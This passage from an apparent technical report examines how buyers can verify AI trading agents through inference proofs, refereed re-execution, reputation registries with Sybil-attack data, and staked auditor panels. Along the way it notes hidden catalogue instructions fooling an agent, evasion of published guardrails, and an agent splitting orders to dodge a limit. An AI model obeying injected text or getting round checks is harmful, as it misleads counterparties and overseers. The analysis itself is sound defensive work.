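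Some methods let a customer verify a model's replies with less computation. In *Maverick* (2026), the server does no extra work, and the customer checks the replies as they arrive. For Llama 4, the customer has to store 3.3 GB of data, which is reasonable for a regular customer but a lot for a seller who deals with the agent once. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a computation, then reveals some of them for checking. The checks take about 12 milliseconds, but the proof includes some of the model's weights, so a laboratory that keeps its model secret might object.

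### What a proof leaves to trust

With a proof of inference, the seller relies on the cryptography and the software that checks it. The FlashProve team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that its protocol rejects false statements. But Pogorelec notes that the system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and working code, and that the team doesn't promise that the three match. Somebody has to check that the formal statements match the claims in the paper.

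The proof also covers a slightly different model from the original. Ordinary inference uses rounded decimals, which are hard to prove anything about, so FlashProve and Sable both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time in a test on encyclopedia text. Sable's versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The new version may be about as capable, but it won't always bargain in the same way, so an auditor should test the version the laboratory will serve.

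A proof shows that the committed weights produced the reply, but nobody outside the laboratory can tell from the fingerprint alone whether those weights belong to the model an auditor examined. The auditor can solve this by demanding proofs during her tests. If she tests the agent's model on Monday and the seller receives a proof with the same fingerprint on Friday, the weights are the ones she tested.

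This is probably the most useful thing such proofs can do for an audit, because model updates are one of the main reasons an audit opinion can go out of date within days. *AViD Workshop 2026* also highlights this application as technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

### Two computers and a referee

Another approach, which takes much less computation, is to have two companies run the same task and investigate only if their answers differ. A majority vote would need three companies, at least two of them honest. In 2011, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum showed how a referee with little computing power can find the right answer as long as at least one company is honest.

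Say the computation has a million steps, and the two companies agree on the starting point but report different results. Each company can produce a hash of the computer's full state after any step. The referee looks for the first point at which they part ways:

1. It asks both for the hash after step 500,000. The hashes match, so the companies still agreed halfway through.
2. It asks for the hash after step 750,000. These differ, so the split lies between 500,000 and 750,000.
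3. It asks for the hash after step 625,000, and so on, halving the range each time.

After 20 rounds, the range is down to a single step, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, just over a million. The companies agree on the state before that step and disagree on the state after it. The referee runs that step to determine who is wrong. It has received 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes, plus whatever data the step needs.

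Lying about the intermediate hashes doesn't help a dishonest company, because it has already accepted the correct starting point and committed to a wrong result. Somewhere its account must include a step from a state both sides accept to one that correct computation can't produce, and the halving leads the referee to that step.

According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), one of the protocols is already in commercial use. Arun and colleagues adapted the method to AI in a system called Verde. Hashing the full state of a large model after every training step would be slow because the state takes up many gigabytes. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each hash took about 15 seconds.

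In Verde, the companies therefore save the state only occasionally. In a dispute, they rerun the stretch where their results first differ, saving the state more often. With 20 saved points at each level, the rerun adds less than 6% to the original work. Once the referee has found the disputed training step, it narrows the dispute to a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication. That operation takes roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The method also works for a model's replies.

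### Why two honest computers can disagree

All of this assumes that honest companies get exactly the same answer, but with AI models they often don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different totals for 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, and then does the same again, for a total of 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

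Graphics chips split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips split them differently. The resulting small differences can tip a close choice between two words, and every later word then depends on that choice. One honest company's agent might therefore accept an offer that the other's refuses. Even if the final answers matched, the hashes would differ. The referee would find a step at which the companies differ and could wrongly rule against an honest company because of the chip it used.

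Arun and colleagues dealt with this by rewriting the common operations so that every chip adds in the same order. This made a model with a billion parameters 58% slower on one fast graphics chip, and on an older chip it took more than three times as long as usual. The first version worked only when the model ran on a single chip, whereas large models run on many. Even so, using two companies and the fixed order took less than ten times as much computing as running the model once, far less than a proof requires.

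An alternative is to accept small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes a compact fingerprint of a model's intermediate values, designed to tolerate harmless rounding differences but still reveal a changed model. However, the checker needs its own copy of the model and gets an approximate answer, not an exact one.

With re-execution, the seller trusts that at least one company is honest and that the referee follows the rules. If both companies lie, the referee can accept a wrong answer. Arun and colleagues warn that companies might collude or share a fault, for example because they rent space in the same data centre.

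For the purchasing agent, the second company would need the US laboratory's model, which the laboratory may not want to hand over. If the laboratory did license the model to two cloud companies, it could give both the same altered version, and their answers would still agree. The second company would also need copies of everything the agent read, because the catalogue and the seller's offers may have changed since.

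### Approved code can still make a bad purchase

Even perfect versions of these methods would show only that a particular program turned particular inputs into a particular output. When the sales agent split 40,000 bearings into ten orders of €19,000, the limit-checking program ran correctly all ten times, and the hardware would have signed ten valid reports. A proof would have confirmed that the acceptance came from the approved model, and a second company that repeated the work would have got the same result.

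The false catalogue entry about the "maximum discount" would also get through, because it fooled the approved model. The test of ATI suggests that attestation helps little here, because the checks did not change how often hidden instructions succeeded. Without the checks, one model had resisted these instructions 93% of the time and two others never had. Both a seller and an attacker could use those figures if they knew which model they faced.

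Jin and colleagues warn developers not to present a report that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. The content filter in their experiment recognised only 54% of unsafe material, so even a valid report would be weak evidence that a given reply was safe. A dishonest owner can also study the guardrail's published code and look for inputs that get past it.

Attestation also covers only what someone chose to measure. ATI compares the model, the tools and the standing instructions, but not the agent's memory. An agent that had learned from its own notes to accept offers too early would still pass every check. The firm could measure the memory too, but then every new note would count as an unapproved change.

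A valid proof also doesn't rule out other runs. The firm could run its agent a hundred times with slightly different prompts, keep the outcome it liked best, and attach a valid proof to that one. Only a record outside the firm's control could reveal the other 99. Listing that one proof in a shared registry, such as the one ERC-8004 proposes for validation results, wouldn't reveal them.

Somebody also has to decide which code to approve. In ATI, the agent's own company decides, so the seller learns only that the French firm is running code it approved itself. Jin and colleagues would have a community of researchers choose good guardrails, and they expect most users to trust its judgement because few will examine the code. For a purchasing agent, the obvious candidate is an auditor, who could examine one version thoroughly and publish its measurement. Any seller could then confirm within milliseconds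 that it was dealing with that version, but it would still have to rely on the auditor's judgement of the version's quality.

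## Reputation registries and false identities

A seller who doesn't want to rely on an auditor's judgement could instead ask the purchasing agent's earlier trading partners. If 300 suppliers report that the agent pays on time and honors its agreements, the seller may not care who examined its code.

Reputation is a shared record of past conduct that strangers use to predict future conduct. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes it from trust, which each party decides privately. An agent can have an excellent record and still not meet one seller's requirements for shipping a €19,000 order of bearings.

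A reputation registry needs no access to the model or the logs, and customers can report on behavior that no test covers, such as whether an agent bargains honestly. But they can only report what they noticed. A buyer who believed in an invented rival customer may leave a very positive review, and the purchasing agent that accepted ten €19,000 orders would probably have rated the seller highly all ten times.

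The record must also meet some conditions before anyone can rely on it. Identities must last, because bad reviews don't hurt an agent that can return under a new name. Reports must come from parties who really dealt with the agent. Scores must be comparable, so that a 4 means the same thing from every reviewer.

### How one party can pose as many

The first two conditions fail if one party can easily create many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examined whether strangers on a network can prevent this without a central authority to vouch for their identities. Douceur made the generous assumptions that every message arrives, everyone can use ordinary cryptography, and attackers have limited resources.

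Two strangers can then prove that they are two only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone. Suppose a group of companies admits any newcomer whose computer solves a hard puzzle within an hour. Douceur proved four results about tests like this:

- An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 50 members.
- If newcomers take the test at different times, an attacker with one computer can pass it again and again, and so create any number of identities.
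- If the group also admits anyone whom three existing members vouch for, an attacker who can pass as three members can vouch for as many more as it likes.
- If 30 honest members test newcomers at different times, an attacker with one ordinary computer can show a different identity to each set of three. Each set vouches for the one it saw, and the attacker ends up with ten.

To keep false identities out, all members would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test all newcomers at the same moment, and each newcomer would need more members to vouch for it than there are attackers. Douceur argues that no large system can meet these conditions. This is a judgement about practice, but it fits AI agents well. New agents appear all day, and the US laboratory has far more computing power than a seller of ball bearings.

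The authority that vouches for identities may be implicit. Douceur points out that systems that identify members by their internet addresses, or by keys built into hardware, rely on whoever assigns the addresses or makes the chips.

Blockchains cope with false identities by counting computing power or deposited money instead of accounts. This protects the ledger, but not a reputation system that stores its reviews there and counts every account as a reviewer.

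### Which scores can resist false identities

Even if nobody can keep false identities out, some ways of calculating scores might stop them from having any effect. Cheng and Friedman (2005) looked for such methods in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*. They treated a reputation system as a network in which members rate each other, and assumed that an attacker can add any number of members and make them rate each other in any way.

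One negative result is that an attacker with false identities can match the top score in any system where scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who gave them. Suppose 20 honest companies have rated each other, and one of them has the top score. An attacker creates 20 false companies and copies the whole pattern of ratings, putting its own agent in the top company's place. The two halves of the network now have the same structure, so the calculation must give the attacker's agent the same score as the top honest company. This is true of a simple average and of any more elaborate formula that treats all members alike.

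A reputation score therefore has to be calculated from a particular participant's point of view. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, calls full personalisation necessary for a system that false identities can't manipulate. Cheng and Friedman also proved that some personalised scores resist such manipulation, provided that an attacker can't gain by lengthening a chain of endorsements or by splitting one chain among several identities.

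Suppose the French firm trusts a steel merchant for up to €10,000, and the merchant trusts an unfamiliar seller for up to €4,000. If nobody else the firm knows has dealt with the seller, the seller's score for the firm is €4,000, the most that can flow along the chain. The seller could create 1,000 false companies that endorse it for millions, but its score would stay at €4,000 because the firm's trust still has to pass through the merchant's €4,000 link. However, the firm must apply that limit to the whole group, because if it allowed each false company €4,000 separately, ten of them could cost it €40,000. *AgentValve* (2026) uses the same property to limit agents' payments.

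This protection has two drawbacks. An honest newcomer with no connection to the firm's contacts gets a score of zero, however good its agent is. The seller's score also depends on who is asking, so the firm's insurer, starting from its own contacts, might get a different figure. A reputation score that resists false identities therefore can't simply be one public number. A system could start all its calculations from the same short list of trusted members, but then everyone would have to trust whoever chose the list.

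### The three registries of ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is the most prominent attempt to build a public reputation system for agents. De Rossi and colleagues proposed it in August 2025, and *AgentValve* reports that the ERC-8004 contracts have been live on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, since January 2026. Copies run on several other blockchains. The design has three registries.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a registration file, which lists the agent's name, its description and the addresses of its services. The owner can change the file or transfer the number to someone else. An agent's record can therefore stay with its number after the software behind it has been replaced, and a dishonest owner could buy a number that has a good record.

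To leave feedback in the reputation registry, a reviewer submits a number, optional tags such as "quality" or "uptime", and an optional link to a file with evidence. In an earlier draft on the Ethereum standards site, scores ran from 0 to 100 and an agent had to sign a permission before a customer could rate it. The deployed function, as listed in Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, has no parameter for that permission. Without it, an agent can't block ratings from unhappy customers, but people who were never customers can also leave feedback. Only the agent's registered owner and operators are barred from rating it.

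Through the validation registry, an agent could ask somebody to check a piece of work and publish a result from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the computation, verify a cryptographic proof or a hardware report, or be a judge whom people trust. This registry would connect reputation with the technical checks described earlier, but its release was delayed. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* reported on 26 April 2026 that it ran only on test networks while a working group finished the procedure for hardware attestation. A researchers' survey of three main networks found no copy by 13 May. In the discussion of the proposal by De Rossi and colleagues, a developer mentions continuing revisions and suggests an extension for using several validators at once. It is unclear whether anyone has launched an official version since.

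The earlier draft warned that Sybil attacks could inflate the reputation of fake agents. The registry was meant to provide data for scoring systems that other companies would build, for instance by giving reviewers reputations of their own. Its summary function averages ratings only from a list of reviewers that the user supplies. This form of personalisation would work well for anyone who already knew which reviewers to trust.

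### What the registries contained in May 2026

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the identity and reputation registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, the three blockchains with the most activity. They collected every registration and piece of feedback from the registries' launch to 13 May 2026, downloaded the linked files, and compared the reviewers with records of x402 payments.

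| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with any feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback without proof of payment or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

Few of the 173,473 registrations were usable agents. On Ethereum, 53% never had a registration file. On BNB Smart Chain, most files were valid but often copies. A single description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", accounted for 49,187 agents, nearly all on that chain. The paper's abstract describes the 3% to 15% as having a "live" service, but the detailed analysis counts agents whose file declares one, so the share that would answer a message could be lower.

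Some of the entries are empty only because companies register identities in bulk and hand them out later, as one platform did with almost 7,000 on Base. The registries have also grown since. ASPERN, a data company, reports on its website that there are 941,317 ERC-8004 registrations, 22% of them with a readable file, though its count may not cover the same blockchains.

The scores were not comparable either. Reviewers used the same field for ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Filtering by tag didn't solve this. On Ethereum, ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter were 86 or higher, which suggests some reviewers were rating out of 5 and others out of 100. Xiong and colleagues also compared 159 agents that had feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and found almost no correlation between their scores on the two chains.

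Missing evidence doesn't prove that a review is false, because a real customer may not have attached any. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made a payment of the kind x402 uses, to anyone. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Some of the rest may have used free services or paid in another way, but a seller can't tell them from reviewers who never dealt with the agent.

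### Tracing reviewers through their first funds

The researchers looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing who sent each reviewer its first funds, who had first funded that sender, and so on. They could do this because every new account needs a little cryptocurrency to pay transaction fees. If account A funded B and B funded C, they put B and C in the same group. They also linked groups across the three blockchains when the same address appeared on more than one.

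| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The test could flag innocent people. If a hundred strangers buy cryptocurrency on the same exchange and each withdraws it to a new account, the exchange's account may be the first funder of all those new accounts. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts, but exchanges often pay out from ordinary accounts, and the paper doesn't mention excluding those. A company that sets up accounts for its customers' agents could cause the same error.

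The test could also miss an attacker who withdraws money from a different exchange for each false reviewer, because the reviewers would have no common source of funds. It also excludes smart contracts, so it can miss accounts funded through one. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts never did anything again. The researchers found this group through a separate analysis that traced the contract's operator.

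Some flagged groups behaved in ways that are unlikely to be due to chance. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 feedback records about 312 agents, roughly three-quarters of all feedback there. Nearly three-quarters of their scores were exactly 70, and they submitted 6,295 records in their busiest 24 hours.

Coordinated feedback isn't always fraudulent. Removing the flagged feedback lowered the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum, among agents that still had other feedback, but raised it by about 9 points on BNB Smart Chain. A group promoting its own agents would be unlikely to give them low scores. Some of these accounts could belong to an automated service that rates every agent it finds, or to somebody attacking competitors. Either way, 20 accounts with one owner represent one opinion, and a seller who counted them as 20 would be misled.

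The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain. The conclusion that the feedback can't support a decision is better supported, because the feedback also has missing evidence and incompatible scales, and neither problem depends on the funding test.

### How far one false rating can move a score

The registry's summary function returns a plain mean, and a mean is easy to manipulate when scores have almost no limits. An attacker who wants to move an agent's mean to a chosen target needs a single rating:

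False rating = (n + 1) × target − n × current mean

Here n is the number of ratings the agent already has. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its mean to zero, and the contract accepts any number up to 1 followed by 38 zeros. More honest ratings don't prevent this, because the attacker can submit a larger negative number.

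The median, the middle value when all ratings are in order, is much harder to move. Suppose a sales agent has ten honest ratings of 80:

| False ratings added | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
| One of −800 | 0 | 80 |
| Nine of 100 | 89.5 | 80 |
| Eleven of 100 | 90.5 | 100 |

Restricting scores to between 0 and 100 would rule out the attack in the second row. The attacker would then need several ratings of 100 to raise the mean, and the more honest ratings an agent had, the more the attacker would need. But most agents have few ratings. Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent on each blockchain needed only one extra rating of 100 to reach a mean of 90, and that 68% to 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

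A median resists manipulation only while fewer than half of the ratings are false. Reviewers flagged by the funding test wrote over 90% of the feedback on two of the three blockchains, so for many agents there the median would reflect the flagged reviewers' ratings.

Each false rating costs a transaction fee, which was typically 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.27 cents on Base, so eleven false ratings on Base would cost about 3 cents. The agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace had received a median of 70 cents through x402. But past income is only a rough guide to what a cheat could steal, and a false reputation that helped to win one €19,000 order would be worth far more.

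### Which repairs bring back a trusted party

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes. They haven't built or tested them, and several need somebody's judgement.

| Recommended change | Whom the parties would have to trust |
|---|---|
| Use one standard test to separate working agents from empty registrations | Almost nobody, as anyone can repeat the test |
| Give each tag a fixed unit and range | Whoever maintains the list of tags |
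| Use a median or trimmed mean, and limit each reviewer's influence | Nobody for the arithmetic, but the limit needs a way to spot one owner behind many accounts |
| Require a payment or a completed task behind each review | The blockchain for payments; whoever attests the task |
| Make influence more expensive, through a deposit or by weighting reviews by money spent | For deposits, whoever decides disputes |
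| Group reviewers by funder or confirmed identity, and limit each group's influence | Whoever interprets the funding records or confirms the identities |

The registry has an optional field for proof of payment, but nobody checks the proof. On Base, 770 records claimed a payment, and the funding test flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as among records with no evidence. Requiring a payment and checking it against the blockchain would remove invented claims, but an owner could still pay its own agent through a second account, since the money returns to the owner.

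Weighting reviews by money spent has the same weakness unless someone charges a fee on each sale. If a marketplace charged 2%, an owner who faked €19,000 of sales would lose €380, rather than a few cents in network fees. That would discourage many cheats, but the parties would again depend on the marketplace.

The last change comes closest to solving the underlying problem. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reads Douceur's result as proof that only trusted certification could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. It adds that a central authority would have to ensure each party gets exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no method for this.

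An imperfect authority could still help a great deal. The Brazilian seller could sign its reviews with a key that its national company register has confirmed. A cheat could set up 50 shell companies, but they would cost €5,000 at an assumed €100 each, compared with about 14 cents for 50 false ratings on Base. The French firm would have to trust the register only about which companies exist, which is much less than it would have to trust an auditor with. Each relying party could decide for itself which countries' registers to accept.

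Confirmed identities would also make bad records harder to escape. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would link an agent's identities on several blockchains and keep a penalty in place even if the owner later removed the link. But if nobody checks who the owner is, they could presumably abandon all the linked identities and start again with new ones.

### A good record on easy jobs

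An agent can have a misleading reputation even if every review is genuine. Tomašev and colleagues point out that it can inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

Suppose two sales agents have each handled 200 orders. The first took only orders for standard bearings and got 99% of them right. The second got 99% of its 100 standard orders right and 90% of its 100 orders for custom heat-resistant bearings. Its overall record is 94.5%, so it ranks below the first agent. If the first agent would get only 60% of custom orders right, a buyer of custom bearings who relies on the ranking will choose the wrong agent.

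Reputation scores can mislead even when nobody intends to manipulate them. An owner who notices that difficult orders lower its agent's score has a good reason to turn them down, and agents with demanding customers will look worse than they are.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. For the sales agents, separate records for standard and custom bearings would correct the ranking, because the first agent would have no record on custom orders. But separate records need a lot of feedback. In the ERC-8004 registries, agents with any feedback averaged between two and seven records each, so splitting them by type of work would leave most categories almost empty. Credentials from an expert body would need fewer records, but the buyer would have to trust that body much as it would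 an auditor.

They also propose scoring how an agent works, such as whether it follows safety rules and explains its reasoning clearly. A cautious agent would then get credit even when a difficult order went wrong for reasons outside its control. However, somebody would have to judge the explanations, and an agent can explain a bad decision persuasively.

Weighting each review by the size of the order is simpler and would at least stop 200 small sales from counting as much as 200 large ones. Price is a crude measure of difficulty, though, since a large order for standard bearings may be easier than a small custom one. It would also help to know which orders an agent refused. A marketplace that forwards every request to the agent could record refusals, but a public registry of completed jobs doesn't include them.

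## Panels of auditors that stake money on their verdicts

A reputation score is little help when an order is unlike any the agent has handled before. The French firm could then ask a panel of auditors to examine how the sales agent behaves, with each auditor depositing money that she loses if she misreports. The firm would have to trust that most of the panel is competent and that honesty pays better than a bribe, but it wouldn't have to trust any particular auditor.

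### How a panel reaches a verdict

Say 500 auditors have joined a scheme of this kind. A typical design works like this:

1. Each auditor deposits a stake.
2. A random draw picks nine of them, and anyone can check the draw afterwards.
3. Each of the nine examines the evidence and publishes a hash of her vote combined with a long random number.
4. Once all the hashes are in, the auditors reveal their votes and random numbers, and anyone can compare these with the hashes.
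5. The majority's verdict stands. Auditors who voted with it earn a fee, and those who voted against it may lose some of their stake.

Auditors are drawn at random, so the seller can't know in advance whom to bribe. If a fifth of a large pool is corrupt, a panel of nine will have a corrupt majority only about 2% of the time. To guard against Sybil attacks, in which one party registers as many auditors, some schemes draw auditors in proportion to their stake, though a rich attacker can still improve its odds of winning seats by staking more.

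The hashes stop auditors from waiting to see how the others vote and then copying them, but auditors can still discuss their verdicts privately before voting.

The case for majority rule is a simple calculation. If nine auditors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, then:

Chance that the majority is right = sum of C(9, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(9−k) for k = 5 to 9 ≈ 98%

C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k auditors out of nine. The panel is wrong 2% of the time, a tenth as often as a single auditor.

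Correlated errors undo most of this gain. Suppose one case in ten contains a trick that fools every auditor, and each auditor is right 89% of the time on the rest. Each auditor is then right 80% of the time overall, but the panel can't be right more than 90% of the time, however large it is. The correlation between two auditors' errors is 0.44 in this example, close to what Kohli found among AI judges. The majority vote of those judges barely beat the best single judge. A dishonest seller would also look for tricks that fool every auditor, so they could appear in more than one case in ten.

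### What it takes to buy a vote

An auditor who cares only about money votes honestly if:

chance of losing the stake × stake > bribe

Suppose the seller offers an auditor €2,000 to pass its sales agent. She has staked €5,000, and there is a 30% chance that the bribe is discovered and she loses her stake. Her expected loss is €1,500, so she accepts. She would refuse if her stake exceeded €6,667. With a stake of €10,000, each vote would cost the seller at least €3,000, and the five votes it needs would cost at least €15,000.

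That is probably enough to protect one €19,000 order. But a panel has to stake more as more people trust its verdict, because a pass that hundreds of buyers rely on might be worth millions to the seller.

The formula also holds only if someone can recognise a false vote. If the scheme punishes whoever disagrees with the majority, a seller who buys five of the nine votes protects the bribed auditors from punishment, and the four honest auditors lose their stakes.

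The seller may not even have to pay. Suppose it promises €11,000 to every auditor who votes to pass the agent, but only if the panel rejects it. An auditor who expects a pass should vote for it to keep her €10,000 stake. If she expects a rejection, she should still vote to pass, because she would come out €1,000 ahead after losing her stake, which is more than the fee of, say, €300 she would give up. If all nine auditors believe the promise and vote for whatever pays them most, the agent passes and the seller owes nothing. The panel scheme could allow appeals to a larger panel or to a court, but then the parties have to trust whoever hears the appeal.

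### How TRUST divides the work

TRUST, published by Huang and colleagues in April 2026, describes a detailed design of this kind for AI. Its panels examine the reasoning an AI model writes down on the way to an answer, because a right answer can come from bad reasoning. In the paper's example, two models give a heart patient the same correct risk score, but one has confused the patient's age with his weight. In the paper's experiments, 27% to 38% of outputs were right for the wrong reasons.

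TRUST splits the reasoning into five levels. For the purchasing agent, they might be:

- **Goal:** buy 4,000 bearings for no more than €20,000.
- **Strategy:** get offers from three suppliers.
- **Tactic:** ask each for a volume discount.
- **Step:** the second supplier is cheapest once shipping is included.
- **Operation:** 4,000 × €4.75 = €19,000.

Three kinds of auditor share the pieces:

| Auditor | Typical work | Assumed error rate | Cost of one check | Time |
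|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Sums, code, data formats | 0% | $0.001 to $0.01 | Under 0.1 seconds |
| AI model | Tactics, easier steps | 5% | $0.01 to $0.10 | 1 to 5 seconds |
| Person | Goals, strategies, hardest steps | 30% | $1 to $10 | Minutes to hours |

People would handle only 5% to 10% of the pieces but account for nearly all the cost. If a negotiation produced 200 pieces, 14 of them went to people, and each piece had five auditors, the audit would cost about $70 to $730, which is affordable for a €19,000 order. An audit without people would take about 7.5 seconds.

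Each auditor sees only one piece of the model's reasoning and a little context, so nobody can copy the whole. But Huang and colleagues concede that auditors may miss an error that spans several pieces. The ten €19,000 orders for bearings are such an error, since an auditor who saw only one order would find it within the limit.

### What the theorem covers

A piece passes if auditors with about two-thirds of the panel's stake approve it. According to the central theorem, if the voting rules and payments meet certain conditions, the chance that the audit rejects sound reasoning stays below a chosen target, honest auditors almost certainly make a profit, and auditors who always vote wrongly almost certainly lose money.

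The first part limits false alarms. A relying party usually worries more about a bad agent passing, and the theorem gives no separate bound for that.

The payments work as follows. An auditor earns R for a correct vote, and a wrong vote costs her P with probability p. If she makes honest mistakes at a rate of ε, then:

Expected earnings per vote = (1 − ε)R − ε × p × P

Huang and colleagues use R = 6, P = 8, ε = 0.3 and p = 0.5, so an honest auditor earns 3 units per vote and one who always votes wrongly loses 4. Over a day of 1,440 votes, they put the chance that a malicious auditor breaks even below 1 in 10²⁷.

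That tiny probability applies to an auditor who votes wrongly every time and takes no bribes. A more realistic cheat sells one vote and votes honestly the rest of the year. Auditors with good reputations face a lower chance of punishment, which the paper sets at 35% or more. An auditor with a perfect reputation can expect 3.36 units from an honest vote and −2.8 from a false one, so a bribe of 7 units, barely more than the fee for one correct vote, is enough to make the false vote more profitable.

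The abstract claims correct verdicts with 30% hostile participation. A two-thirds threshold can tolerate nearly a third of the votes being hostile, but only if everyone else votes correctly. In the paper's example, five people judge a piece, each member has a 10% chance of being hostile, honest members err 30% of the time, and at least four votes must be right. The paper puts the chance of a correct verdict at 84.7%. But each member votes correctly only 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the time, so the paper's formula gives about 39%. If each member has a 30% chance of being hostile, it gives about 18%. A larger panel wouldn't help, because 63% is below the two-thirds that the rule requires.

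The theorem still holds, but panels of people with these error rates don't meet its conditions. Panels of AI models do much better in theory. If each model errs independently 5% of the time, at least four out of five will be right about 98% of the time. The paper gets this figure by assuming that AI auditors are never hostile, but whoever runs such a model can choose its instructions.

It also assumes that auditors' errors are independent. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that AI models may make similar mistakes, and suggest using different model families and adding correlation to the calculations. But they haven't recalculated the guarantee with correlated errors, and the experiments described earlier suggest that using different model families may not help much on its own.

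### How TRUST did in tests

Huang and colleagues ran the main accuracy test for an earlier version in October 2025. They used 200 worked answers in which every reasoning step was already labeled, so they could compare verdicts with the labels. They flipped a share of the votes at random to imitate corrupt auditors.

| Votes flipped | TRUST | Majority vote of AI models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
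| None | 72.4% | 68.7% | 67.7% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 64.9% | 64.2% |
| 20% | 63.4% | 61.4% | 60.5% |

TRUST came first in every row, but its lead was small for a test on 200 answers. The paper states that the lead grows as corruption increases, but in its own figures the lead over majority voting shrinks from 3.7 points to 2.0. At 20% corruption, TRUST's result also varied by 3.8 points either way between runs. Random flips are also a mild form of corruption, since a bribed panel would vote honestly on almost everything and flip its votes only on the agent the briber cared about.

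A second test measured whether models favoured their own reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, approved its own reasoning 44 percentage points more often than another model's, while a small DeepSeek model was harsher on its own work. Huang and colleagues report that TRUST removed this bias, but it was right only 34.1% of the time, compared with 60.9% for GPT-OSS-20B alone.

In a third test, 15 doctoral students joined the programs and AI models to check ten school mathematics problems. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding errors without raising false alarms, the mixed panel scored 0.89 and the students alone scored 0.77. When the researchers cut the reasoning into pieces at random or at fixed lengths, the score fell to 0.40. Ten problems are too few for firm conclusions, but whoever decides how to divide the reasoning evidently has a lot of influence over the verdict.

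The April paper adds a test closer to the purchasing agent's situation. Huang and colleagues had the network approve sensitive actions, such as payments, before agents carried them out. Harmful actions fell from 8.2% to 0.4%, and the agents completed slightly more of their tasks. The checks added 8.3% to the cost and about a third of a second of delay. The comparison was with agents that nobody supervised, so a single central checker might have done just as well.

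### Paying for agreement

In TRUST, a "correct" vote is one that agrees with the consensus. This works well for arithmetic, because auditors who check 4,000 × €4.75 should all get the same answer. It works less well for judging whether the sales agent bargains honestly, because nobody has a known correct answer to compare the votes with. An auditor who finds a subtle trick and expects the others to miss it also expects to lose money by reporting it.

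*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem with ratings on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one. If the site pays her for agreeing with the next buyer, she will not report her bad experience.

Their solution, peer prediction, pays her for how well her report predicts somebody else's. Their example is about product ratings, but its numbers can serve for sales agents. Suppose half of all sales agents bargain honestly. An auditor's test comes out clean 85% of the time for an honest agent and 45% of the time for a dishonest one. A central organiser knows these figures and converts each auditor's report into a forecast of what another auditor will report:

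| Her report | Forecast that the other reports "clean" | Forecast that the other reports "problem" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71% | 29% |
| Problem | 54% | 46% |

Her score is the natural logarithm of the forecast's probability for what the other auditor then reported. Scores are always negative, and closer to zero is better. The organiser can add a fixed sum so that nobody has to pay.

Suppose an auditor's test finds a problem. The other auditor still has a 54% chance of reporting "clean", so a scheme that paid for agreement would tempt her to say "clean" too. Under peer prediction, an honest report earns −0.69 on average, while saying "clean" earns −0.75 because the resulting forecast overstates the chance that the other auditor will report "clean". As long as she expects the other auditor to be honest, her best choice is to be honest too, even if nobody ever learns the truth about the agent.

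But the advantage of honesty is so small that, at €1,000 a point, a €100 bribe would outweigh it. The organiser can raise the payments, and Miller and colleagues show that large enough payments also make it worthwhile to do the test properly. In the example, an auditor who skips the test and reports "clean" scores −0.656 on average, against −0.632 for one who does it. If the test costs her €300, a point has to be worth about €12,500 for the difference in scores to cover it. Her pay for reporting "clean" would then vary by about €11,000 depending on what a stranger reported, which would deter many honest auditors.

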